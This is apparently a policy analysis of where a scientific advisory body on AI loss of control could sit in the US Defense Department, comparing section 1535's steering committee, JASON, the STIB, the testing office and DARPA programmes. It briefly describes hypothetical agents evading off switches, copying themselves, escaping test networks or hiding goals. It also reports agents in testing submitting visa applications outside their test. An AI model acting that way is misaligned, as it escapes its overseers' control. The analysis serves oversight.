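Congress has already ordered the department to create a group on advanced AI at this level. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the National Defense Authorization Act, gave the Secretary until 1 April 2026 to establish it. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, co-chair the committee. Feinberg and General Christopher Mahoney held those posts in June 2026.

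The other named members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau. The undersecretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget also have seats, as does the head of the AI office. Michael and Stanley are therefore members, but neither is in charge. The Secretary can add people from the services, other parts of the department and "innovation centers".

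Section 1535 does not name the undersecretary for policy, DARPA's director or the department's chief weapons tester to the committee. The tester's absence is odd because the committee has to write a policy for evaluating advanced AI. Hegseth could add the tester as a representative of another part of the department.

The committee has six main duties:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that now exist, and for reducing their risks, including systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence (AGI);
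- forecast how AI models and the technologies behind them will develop, including AI agents, new chips and computing infrastructure;
- assess how US adversaries may develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI;
- analyse what would happen if the department connected advanced AI to its own networks and systems;
- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with technical and ethical guardrails, resource needs and measurable goals;
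- study the threats from an adversary's use of advanced AI and develop options for defending against them.

The strategy must also assess how AI will affect commanders, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" through technical, policy or operational controls. This duty comes closest to the advisory body's subject, but it requires only an assessment. Section 1535 does not require every military AI system to have a working override.

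Section 1535 does not contain the terms "alignment" or "loss of control". The guardrails are meant to preserve human decision-making "to the extent practical" and to prevent misuse, which usually means people using AI for harmful purposes. A committee could cover both topics thoroughly but say little about a model that pursues goals nobody gave it. It could also leave the models already in use to a separate assessment team that section 1533 of the same act assigns to the AI office.

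The committee must meet at least once every three months. The Deputy Secretary must send its findings to the congressional defense committees by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part, though he may put classified material in an annex. The committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027.

### How section 1535 differs from Senator Rounds's bill

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had proposed a similar committee on 31 July 2025 in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). His bill named the same officials and co-chairs and set the same reporting deadline and end date. It focused on how the department could adopt AGI and how adversaries might use it.

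| Subject | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AGI | Advanced AI, including AGI |
| Definition of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical |
| Ability of humans to override AI | Not mentioned | The committee must assess it |
| Policy for reducing the risks of advanced AI | Not mentioned | The committee must write one |
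| Minimum number of meetings | None | One every three months |

The final law is more useful than Rounds's bill to anyone worried about loss of control. The bill would have allowed the committee to write a strategy for buying AGI, including loans and purchase commitments, without considering whether a commander could switch it off.

The enacted text leaves AGI undefined, although an earlier version of the act had defined it (Kraus 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The lack of a definition lets the committee examine a dangerous system without first arguing about whether it counts as AGI, but it also lets officials who want to postpone the subject say that AGI is still far off.

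### Whether the committee has met

No public record shows that the department has established the committee or that it has met. Basumallik and colleagues found nothing in public materials up to 30 June 2026, almost three months after the deadline, and no later announcement is known. The act does not require the department to announce either event, so the committee may be working without publicity.

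Even if the committee started on time, it may meet only three or four times before its report is due, according to the same analysis. Congress gave it no staff or budget. Its members already have demanding jobs and may send subordinates with less authority, who could write a report that satisfies Congress while putting off the difficult disagreements. A better outcome is also possible, according to the analysis, since the department has used similar committees to make progress on software and autonomous systems.

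Congressional interest could help, but it may also pull the committee towards other subjects. On 3 March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days (Banks 2026, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*). His suggested questions were mostly about China, including how to estimate its progress, detect secret data centres and stop it from sabotaging American models. He also asked whether AI could speed up its own development so much that one country gained a lasting lead, but not whether the US military could lose control of its own systems.

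The steering committee may also have a rival in the department's AI office. An amendment filed in the U.S. House (2026) in June would put the head of that office in charge of the department's preparations for AGI. If Congress adopted it, the office would still be responsible for that work after the steering committee's authority ended.

### What outside scientists could add

The committee's named members are generals, admirals and senior civilian officials, and no seat is set aside for outside scientists. Hegseth might be able to admit one through the seats for innovation centres, since section 1535 defines the innovation ecosystem to include academic institutions. One scientist at a quarterly meeting could answer questions but could not review test results for dozens of systems. The advisory body could review those results between meetings and send its findings to the co-chairs.

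For example, the committee has to assess whether people can override AI. A service's second-ranking officer might check that a battle-management agent has an off switch and that an operator knows where it is. The scientists would ask whether the agent had ever worked around the switch in tests, whether it could have copied itself elsewhere before being shut off, and how long an operator would take to notice. They would also ask whether the switch stops only one copy or all the copies on different networks. With those answers, the co-chairs could decide whether the agent was ready for wider access.

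The scientists could also improve the forecasts. They could identify abilities that would make current controls inadequate, such as breaking out of a sealed test network, instead of guessing when AGI will arrive. They could then recommend a test for each ability, and officials could agree in advance what to do if a model passed it. This would give the scientists an agreed limit to test against, as Sandia's engineers had for nuclear weapons.

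A new group would be too late to contribute much to the January 2027 report. It would have more influence during the following eleven months, when the committee still exists but has no more reports to produce. Basumallik and colleagues think work in this period could affect the department more than the report, provided Congress keeps asking about it.

The advisory body should have its own charter or statute. If its existence depended on the steering committee, dissolving the committee would remove both its legal basis and its main reader. The body would also need permission to write to Feinberg between the committee's meetings, since a model can gain new access or fail in much less than three months.

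### The Office of Net Assessment

The closest precedent for a small group of analysts advising the Secretary is the Office of Net Assessment, which the department created in 1973. The office compared US military strength with that of other countries and looked decades ahead. Its director advised the Secretary and Deputy Secretary directly, and outside contractors wrote many of its studies. Andrew Marshall, its first director, stayed until January 2015.

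The Office of Net Assessment had access to the Secretary, but according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), its influence often depended on the Secretary's priorities and his personal relationship with the director. Donald Rumsfeld, for instance, relied heavily on Andrew Marshall, then the director, in the early 2000s. The advisory body would face the same difficulty, and it might lose its influence when a new Secretary took office.

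Hegseth disestablished the office on 13 March 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025), his memo ordered its civilian employees reassigned to other "mission critical positions" and its military staff returned to their services, and cancelled related contracts. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, suggested that the office would reopen with a new focus on the most pressing security problems, but did not explain how its work would change.

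The department reportedly restored the office later with a smaller budget, but the official record of June 2026 still lists it among disestablished positions and names no director after James Baker, whose term ended the day it closed. Either way, the old staff had scattered by then and their studies had been interrupted.

People disagreed about whether the office should be closed. A month before the closure, Senator Chuck Grassley accused it of "egregious waste, fraud and abuse", according to Blaze Media's *Hegseth razing Pentagon think tank linked to Crossfire Hurricane*. In *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, the defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich argued from the office's history that Hegseth should urgently reconsider. An office that studies events decades away cannot easily prove its value to a sceptical Secretary, and the AI scientists would have the same difficulty.

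The office did last more than fifty years, though, under Secretaries from both parties. A body that reports directly to the Secretary can therefore do patient, long-term work, but a Secretary can end that work with a single memo.

### The Defense Policy Board

The Defense Policy Board is closer to the advisory body in legal form, since it is an advisory committee of outside members. According to the Department of War's *Defense Policy Board*, it advises the Secretary and Deputy Secretary through the undersecretary for policy, in response to specific tasks from one of the three. If the AI scientists had a charter like this, they could not investigate a worrying test unless one of these officials asked them to, and their answer would go to an undersecretary first.

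Hegseth removed the board's members in April 2025 after a 45-day review. He wrote in a memo that the department needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes", NOTUS reported in *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge*. An official notice in August announced the board's return, but Hegseth did not name new members until late June 2026, so he went about fourteen months without one of his main sources of outside advice.

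The new board has 15 members, including its chairman, former trade representative Robert Lighthizer, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026), members serve for one to four years, with annual renewals. The August notice said they would give their best judgement without representing a particular point of view. But members who need the Secretary's approval every year have a reason to avoid giving unwelcome advice, even if he never threatens them.

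This practice predates Hegseth. The Trump administration replaced many members of the department's advisory committees in late 2020, and Secretary Lloyd Austin removed the new appointees soon afterwards. A group that studies loss of control needs members who remember earlier incidents and can compare several generations of models. It would lose much of that knowledge if each administration replaced all its members.

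### The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has much stronger statutory protection than an ordinary adviser. The director's office oversees realistic trials of new weapons to find out whether they work and whether troops can survive using them. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam and a failed anti-aircraft gun. The director reports to both the Secretary and Congress, so the office should have been better placed than any other to deliver bad news safely.

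On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. His memo, quoted by DefenseScoop, limited the staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, with no more than one member of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career officials. Hegseth said an internal review had found functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year and make the office more efficient.

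The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The testing office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the memo, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number of posts later recovered somewhat, but unevenly.

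| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The recovery in cyber assessment is relevant because testing whether an AI agent can escape a network requires similar skills. But the office also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, as Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported. Work on a new subject such as loss of control would probably have begun in a unit like that.

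The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, been cancelled or merged, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee others. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, including some outside their expertise.

Two of the office's practical losses would be especially damaging to a group of cleared scientists. Hegseth ended the office's contractor support within seven days, and staff then went about two months without proper access to test data managed by the Institute for Defense Analyses. The office also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. Without such workspace, the scientists could have nowhere to read classified test reports, even with clearances.

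The office also lost standing. Its senior civilian deputies had ranked roughly with two-star generals when they dealt with the services, but the office replaced them with lower-ranking staff who took on the deputy roles as a second job. A programme manager takes less risk in ignoring a junior official than in ignoring a two-star equivalent.

Hegseth defended a similar trade-off when he announced wider changes to weapons buying in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His argument had some merit, since people can also die when weapons arrive late. GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, and it did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. The loss of posts and data access is easier to verify than GAO's warning about undetected problems, which drew partly on the judgement of the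 testers, who had an interest in getting their colleagues back.

In a sharp reply to Hegseth on 12 August 2026, members of the House and Senate armed services committees put the staff cut at about 74 percent and the budget cut at almost 80 percent (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They said the department had still not produced any analysis to justify the decision, and asked who had calculated the savings. The department had also failed to send Congress a required report on how the reorganisation affected testing, and that report was overdue as of May.

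The lawmakers pointed to section 904 of the fiscal year 2026 act, which Congress passed after the cuts. It requires the Secretary to request enough money for the test director to carry out the office's legal duties, including money for outside research centres. The lawmakers believed the department was not meeting this requirement. But section 904 sets no minimum number of staff, so Hegseth can argue that 45 people are enough, and Congress then has to prove him wrong or set a number itself.

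### What a law for the advisory body should include

Congress had protected the test director's post, but Hegseth could describe some of the staff's work as non-statutory. A law for the advisory body should therefore list the body's work as well as the post, and require the department to give the scientists test results and secure rooms.

A legal minimum staff size matters more for a small group than for a large one. If a Secretary cut a group from twelve people to three, those three could attend meetings and sign reports but could not study many systems. Staggered fixed terms would make it harder to replace everyone at once, and Congress could require the Secretary to explain any early dismissal in writing.

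These protections would have drawbacks. Congress might fix a group's size and duties and then find that the technology had changed. A Secretary forced to keep advisers he distrusts can also stop inviting them to meetings. The scientists would be best off with a Secretary who wants their help and a law that preserves the group when he leaves.

The law should also require that the scientists' reports go directly to Congress, so that the armed services committees still have them if the department takes them offline. By the end of July 2026 the department had removed all of the test office's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to the lawmakers' letter. The lawmakers argued that existing law requires an unclassified version of each report and that Congress had always meant the public to see it.

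## Under the undersecretary for research and engineering

The department usually puts its outside science advisers under the research undersecretary, and a group studying loss of control would fit easily there. The scientists would work close to people who understand the technology, and their main reader, Emil Michael, could change several AI programmes on his own authority. But Michael is also in charge of speeding up the department's use of AI. In 2019 one of his predecessors, Michael Griffin, cancelled the contract for JASON, the existing group the advisory body would most resemble, even though other agencies still wanted its studies.

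### What the office controls

Michael's office employs scientists and engineers who plan the department's research and review its technical projects. It also sponsors MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, two of the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists' proposal named as possible assessors of frontier models. The advisory body could probably get programmers and testers through the office's existing agreements with these centres, without waiting for a new contract.

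Because DARPA and the AI office both answer to Michael, he can connect research with systems already in use. If a DARPA project found a better way to detect a model that hides its abilities, Michael could tell the AI office to try the method on a model it supplies to troops, and the scientists could study the results. A group inside DARPA or the AI office would have to ask the other office for help.

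Research staff can also turn a commander's worry into a question that scientists can answer. If a commander wants to know whether a model is safe, an engineer would ask how often it tries to get around a blocked network connection, and whether it does so less often after retraining.

Michael, the research undersecretary, may soon have more power over research money. The House Armed Services Committee's proposed defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would let him certify certain research budgets and set standards for adequate science and technology spending across the department. He could then object if a service neglected research on AI reliability, though he could equally use the power to favour faster fielding.

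### The Science, Technology and Innovation Board

The office's main source of outside advice is now the Science, Technology and Innovation Board (STIB). The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) announced on 29 January that Hegseth had decided to create it by merging two older boards. The Defense Science Board, created in 1956, consisted mostly of technical experts who wrote detailed studies. The Defense Innovation Board, created in 2016, had more members from business and made broader recommendations, Aerospace America reported in August.

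Outside advisers can shape the department's AI policy, but a later Secretary can leave their work out of his plans. The innovation board had some success with AI safety when it proposed the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for an off switch. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* pointed out that Hegseth's January strategy does not mention these principles.

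The Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Charter*, filed on 25 February 2026, allows Hegseth, Feinberg and Michael to each give the board tasks, but only in writing. The board reports to Hegseth or Feinberg through Michael, who may act on its advice. It can have up to 40 members and costs about $7.1 million a year, including the equivalent of three full-time staff. Members serve without pay for one to four years, subject to annual renewal. The board will end in February 2028 unless the department renews it.

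The Department of War announced that Hegseth had approved 33 members by 27 May. They include two former DARPA directors, Steven Walker and Victoria Coleman, and a former acting defense secretary, Christopher Miller. The chairman is Milan Nikolich of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does a lot of defense work. He was a senior official in the research undersecretary's office from 2018 to 2020.

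Michael has a lot of influence over who joins. A department employee assigned to the board draws up a shortlist, Michael reviews it in consultation with Hegseth's liaison to the White House, and Hegseth or Feinberg makes the appointments.

The board has two standing panels. The panel on strategic options looks for ideas that would keep US forces dominant, in areas such as cyber operations and electronic warfare. The panel on national security innovation studies how the department finds and adopts new technology, including "emerging and disruptive technologies". That panel could study loss of control without a change to its remit, but only if one of the three officials asked.

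According to its website, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board has a wider audience that includes the other undersecretaries and the chairman and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but the research undersecretary directs its topics. A worried commander could therefore read the board's reports but would have no authority to commission one.

The board held a closed meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, on 12–14 May, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). Michael closed it after consulting the department's lawyers, because the members would discuss classified matters. The agenda covered a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and whether the department should add it to its official group of major test ranges.

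Congress had ordered that study and another on how the department should organise its software work. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Current Efforts* (2026) lists only these two studies and the standing panels' general assignments. The board has not announced a study of AI risk. A former senior defense official told Defense One that the board should examine "all aspects of AI", including ethics and the direction of research.

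Congress ordered both of the board's first specific studies and could order one on loss of control in the same way. The Senate Armed Services Committee has also proposed writing the board into law, which would make it harder for a Secretary to let it lapse. The proposal is in the committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027, which stalled in August after a failed vote. The future of the annual defense act was still uncertain on 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

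### What would happen to an alignment panel

Hegseth, Feinberg or Michael could add an alignment panel to the board by written order. This would be the quickest way to start the advisory body, because the panel could use the board's staff, budget and arrangements for handling classified information. Panels normally have up to 15 members, enough to review test results and deployment plans.

The panel would have trouble delivering an urgent warning, because the charter forbids panels and their members to give updates or reports, spoken or written, directly to any federal official or member of the armed forces. A scientist on the panel who saw evidence that an agent could escape a test network could not send that evidence to the commander about to use the agent. The panel would have to take its finding to the full board, which would discuss it at a formally announced meeting.

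Under its charter, the board expects to meet four times a year, although Aerospace America found a figure of about eight in a federal database. Federal rules normally require 15 days' public notice of a meeting, except in urgent cases. After the discussion, the full board votes and briefs Michael, who typically signs and distributes the final report, according to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Meetings*. Studies usually take about a year, and the shortest take a few months. The department has a 30-day target for new models, so it might replace a model several times before the panel finished studying it.

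A department employee could informally get around some of this delay. The employee must attend every panel meeting from start to finish, so they would hear a worrying finding on the day the scientists discussed it. They can also call a meeting of the full board. But the charter does not require them to alert anyone else in the meantime.

Access to classified documents would also be slow. Members have to request a reading session at least 30 days ahead, and sessions take place only just before or after a related meeting. For the most tightly restricted programmes, usually only the chairman and the leaders of a study can read the material. These rules come from a draft web page that still contains staff notes, so they may change. The draft's section on how members register a dissenting opinion contains only the words "NEED CONTENT". An alignment panel would need a procedure for dissent, because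 specialists often disagree about what a misalignment test proves.

The charter also keeps the board from advising on individual purchases. The panel could recommend that the department isolate a class of AI agents from the internet. But officials could object if it advised the Air Force against buying a particular model, even if only that model were dangerous.

A Defense Science Board task force on generative AI is a recent precedent. Heidi Shyu, then the research undersecretary, set it up in October 2023. In the Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2023), she asked it to consider the technology's military uses and weaknesses, and how to prevent unintended harm. Its staff could request information from any part of the department, but its members could not use the department's networks. The task force had to finish within 12 months and has no known public report.

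A temporary panel like this could advise on general policy, but it could not follow a series of models over several years. A standing panel could, but it would still have to report through the board. Federal rules would require a panel that advised officials directly to meet the same openness requirements as a full committee. An advisory body that needs to send warnings quickly would therefore be better off with its own charter or a contract.

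### JASON from 1960 to 2002

JASON worked under contract, and its history is the best available evidence of how much the choice of host matters. Physicists founded it in 1960 with money from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA). The Institute for Defense Analyses managed the group at first, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation later took over. The members, mostly professors, write their studies together each summer.

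JASON has chosen its own members from the start. In 2002, DARPA's director, Tony Tether, wanted it to accept three people he had selected. JASON refused, and Tether ended DARPA's sponsorship. This threatened the whole group, because other agencies also paid for their studies through DARPA. Ann Finkbeiner describes the dispute in her history of the group, *The Jasons* (2006).

Several members of Congress objected, and the office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering took over the contract. That office was senior to DARPA and was the forerunner of Michael's office. JASON kept control of its membership, so in this case a more senior office protected the scientists from DARPA.

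JASON also studied AI for its new host. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD* (2017), it warned that engineers could not yet verify deep-learning systems the way they verify other software, and that this could hold back the use of such systems in weapons. So the research office had already asked cleared outside scientists about the reliability of military AI nine years before the present proposal.

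### The cancellation of 28 March 2019

By 2019 JASON depended on an unusual contract between the department and MITRE. The contract set general terms, and an agency that wanted a study added a "task order", a small contract with its own subject and payment. An official explained to Aftergood (2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*) that this allowed any government agency, including the CIA and the Census Bureau, to commission JASON.

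The five-year contract was due to expire on 31 March 2019. The department began arranging a similar replacement in November 2018. It invited bids and planned to name the winner in mid-March, but cancelled the competition on 28 March.

A department letter to MITRE gave the official reason for not replacing the JASON contract, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*. The department had expected to need several studies, but Griffin's office now needed only one, so a new contract for an open-ended number of studies did "not make economic sense". *Pentagon Cans JASON Even as Group Works Three Studies for NNSA* (Leone, 2019) reports that the remaining study was on electronic warfare. A spokeswoman denied that the office had "terminated" the contract, and she was technically correct because the department had let it expire without replacing it.

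The result was much the same for JASON. A person familiar with the programme told Defense One that it was set up to produce 10 to 15 studies a year and could not run on just one. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, was planning three studies, on ageing plutonium, detecting nuclear explosions, and the cyber security of equipment. Griffin's office had based its decision on its own needs, but the decision also left the NNSA without a way to order them.

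Aftergood saw the cancellation as part of a wider trend of federal agencies limiting independent scientific advice. The Navy had recently ended its own research advisory committee. But the official who explained the contract to him did not know why the department had cancelled it, and Griffin's office refused to discuss the matter with him.

Griffin's later conduct makes the economic explanation less convincing. Levinson (2019), in *Inside a Trump-era purge of military scientists at a legendary think tank*, reported that the head of the NNSA, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, offered to take responsibility for JASON and needed only Griffin's signature, which he refused to give. If his only concern had been the cost to his office, he could have let another agency pay. The account relies partly on NNSA officials and people connected with JASON, who had reason to be angry with him, and it does not establish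 his other motives. He may have disliked outside advice, doubted JASON's value, or objected to how the transfer would work.

### How JASON survived

The NNSA kept JASON going without Griffin's help, and by 25 April 2019 it had published a request for bids on its own JASON contract. On 3 May a bipartisan group of lawmakers from both chambers wrote to the acting Secretary of Defense. They noted that the NNSA had sustained JASON for the coming year and asked for a permanent home for it in the research office, the acquisition office or the NNSA.

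The Federation of American Scientists doubted that Congress should make the research office sponsor JASON again, arguing that compulsory sponsorship would be pointless if the sponsor was indifferent to the group's work. Congress nevertheless directed the department to seek JASON's advice in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. JASON survived, and in March 2024 the National Science Foundation published a JASON report on research security.

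JASON had customers across the government, but they all depended on one contract, so the office that controlled it could endanger the whole group. An advisory body on loss of control would be safer if a second agency could order studies and pay for them under its own contract. The NNSA could do this for nuclear systems, and the Commerce Department's AI centre for commercial models.

The cancellation of JASON's contract does not show that Griffin punished the group for a particular finding. No published account identifies a study that led to the cancellation, and the official letter contains no criticism of the group's work. The case is therefore not proof that one unwelcome AI report would end an advisory group's contract, though scientists with that worry can fairly conclude that a sponsor may end a group without fully explaining why.

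The research office's support for JASON has also varied under different leaders. The office took the group in when DARPA's director cut it off, but 17 years later the office's own chief tried to end the arrangement. Will Roper, a former member of the Defense Innovation Board, told Aerospace America that such a board can be "hugely impactful" or a "complete nothing burger", depending partly on whether the department's leaders welcome its advice.

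The board and JASON offer two models for an advisory body under Michael:

| Question | Panel of the STIB | JASON under its contract before 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order a study? | Hegseth, Feinberg or Michael, or Congress by law | Any federal agency that paid for it |
| Who chooses the members? | Hegseth or Feinberg, from a list Michael reviews | The existing members |
| Who receives the findings first? | The full board | The agency that ordered the study |
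| What can end the group? | The board's charter lapses, or officials dissolve the panel | The research office does not renew the contract |

JASON's model suits a group that has to work quickly and choose its own experts. Its weakness, apart from the contract, is that the agency ordering a report owns it and can try to keep it from the public. In 2019 DARPA refused to release an unclassified 2016 JASON report on space warfare. A sponsor could withhold a warning about a military AI system in the same way, unless the contract required it to share the warning with someone else.

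### Emil Michael's other jobs

Whichever model the department chose, the scientists would write mainly for Michael, who oversees the AI office and the Barrier Removal Board. Since October he has also helped lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which is working on how companies report AI incidents.

President Trump announced the force on 4 October 2026, days after leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

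The task force has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and recommend how the government should oversee it. Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet, reported that it will also review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and system failures. Clayton has called incident reporting a central priority, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He wants a process for alerting companies and agencies to possible harms in time for them to respond.

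One case he cited was a minor example of agents acting outside their test. During testing between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. The State Department did not process any of them, and the agents did not break into its systems. Clayton said he was considering mandatory reporting for AI developers. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the force later described reporting and fixing such incidents as a national security duty, but it did not explain how the government would enforce that duty.

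The task force is also looking for ways to check companies' safety claims independently. Kupor said the government was not "just going to sit around" and wait for companies to declare their work done, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He and Clayton oppose slowing American AI development because they think other countries would continue theirs.

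These public statements are mostly about AI companies and don't specify who would report an incident if a military unit lost control of a model on a classified network, where the company might not see it. Michael is well placed to raise this question because he helps lead the force and supervises the office that supplies many of the department's models. Scientific advisers could tell him which details an incident report needs, such as what access the model had and whether the operators could stop it.

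### Whether Michael should be the main reader

Michael's several jobs create a conflict of interest. If the scientists found that an agent in one of Hegseth's seven priority AI projects ignored a stop command in some tests, their warning would count against a programme that Michael is supposed to speed up. He could decline to order a follow-up study, narrow its questions, or take a long time to sign the report. His own board might then hear the project leader's request to waive further tests. All of this could happen in good faith, because an official who believes that slow fielding leads to deaths may find a few bad test results unconvincing.

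However, few officials could do more with the same warning. Michael could tell the AI office to withdraw the agent that day, ask DARPA to study the fault, and instruct the Barrier Removal Board to leave the tests in place. He could also raise the problem with Clayton at the White House. An independent reviewer with no programmes to run would have to persuade someone like Michael to do all this. Michael also has a reason to be careful, because he is responsible for both speed and safety and could not easily blame another office for an accident.

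The undersecretary can order a change at once, but he cannot give orders to combatant commanders, and units that rely on a model need time to replace it, as the slow removal of Anthropic's models showed. The department would need to plan in advance how to switch off a widely used agent, in case the scientists found a reason to do it.

Michael's power to act would be most useful when the evidence is clear and he can fix the problem within his own programmes. His conflict of interest matters more when the evidence is early and disputed, which is when the department would most need outside scientists. An advisory body in his office should therefore be able to start some studies without his permission. Its contract or charter should also require it to send each serious warning to Feinberg and Michael at the same time, and require Michael to answer in writing within a fixed number of days. He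 could still reject the advice, but Feinberg would know why.

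## Inside DARPA

An advisory body inside DARPA would work beside research managers who can fund experiments to test its warnings. The agency already funds work on keeping AI agents within limits, and it has taken advice from a standing group of outside scientists since 1987. However, DARPA does not decide which AI systems the armed forces use, so the body would have to persuade someone elsewhere in the department to act on its evidence.

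### How DARPA works

DARPA pays outside organisations to do its research. A programme manager chooses a problem, invites proposals and funds a group of companies and universities to work on it for a few years. According to *The DARPA Model*, a scholarly account of the agency, managers serve for three to five years, and DARPA readily ends projects that are not working. Fisher (2019), in slides for computing researchers, put terms at two to six years and annual turnover at about 25 percent. At that rate, most of the managers who helped set up an advisory body would be gone within three years.

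When a programme ends, DARPA tries to pass the results to a military service or another office that can use them. The recipient decides whether to pay for further development and whether to field the product. A good method for catching deceptive models could go unused if no service has budgeted for it.

Most of DARPA's research on AI reliability belongs to its Information Processing Techniques Office, which took that name in May (DARPA, 2026). One of the office's aims is to "mitigate risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests", according to DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office*. That aim is closer to the advisory body's subject than anything in Hegseth's AI strategy or in section 1535.

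The office also has an open call for ideas, DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), which runs until June 2027 and allows classified work. It excludes research that mainly produces "evolutionary improvements". An advisory body would need both new ways to detect hidden goals, which might qualify, and the same safety tests run on every new model, which probably would not.

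### AI Quantified

AI Quantified (AIQ) is a DARPA programme that looks for mathematical guarantees of what a generative AI system can and cannot do. Developers usually test a model with sets of questions. But DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* points out that a model may answer differently when someone rewords a question, so a good score does not guarantee good performance in use. DARPA wants guarantees at three levels, from a single problem up to broader classes of problems.

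Some of the teams write theories that predict a model's outputs within proven limits, and others try to break those predictions on full-size models. The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract for the testing, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Kitware's tools generate difficult and unfamiliar problems, which are the most likely to expose a theory that works only on familiar ones.

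Suppose a theory predicts that a model can complete at most 1 percent of a certain class of network break-ins. If the prediction held up under the kind of testing Kitware does, officials would have a much better reason to connect the model to a network than a clean result from a few dozen trials would give them. They would still not know whether the model would attempt a break-in, because a limit on its ability is little evidence of its goals. The limit would also help only if the class included the break-in that the model eventually tried.

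The programme is some way from such a result. Patrick Shafto, who manages it and so had no reason to understate its progress, wrote after the first year that there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He was writing in *Combining theory and benchmarks*, the abstract of a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference. According to Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026*, the talk included work on using AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Kitware has also presented a workshop paper on "evaluation cards", which record what a developer claims about a system and the conditions under which evaluators test the claim.

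AIQ has two phases of 18 months each, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for ways to guarantee the performance and accuracy*. It should therefore end in about 2028, whether or not the theories work.

### SABER and CLARA

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) deals with enemy attacks on AI systems. Researchers have often tricked AI systems in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. DARPA argues that these results may not show how well an attack would work in a real operation. It therefore wants a "red team", which attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses, equipped with tools for testing autonomous ground and air systems.

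SABER covers few of the systems most likely to escape control. DARPA told applicants in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that language models were outside the programme's scope. SABER studies "discriminative" AI, which sorts inputs into categories, such as software that picks out vehicles in a camera image. Such software can make terrible mistakes, but it cannot plan a way out of a network. The red team's skills may still be useful, since DARPA also said that experience attacking language models would probably be somewhat relevant.

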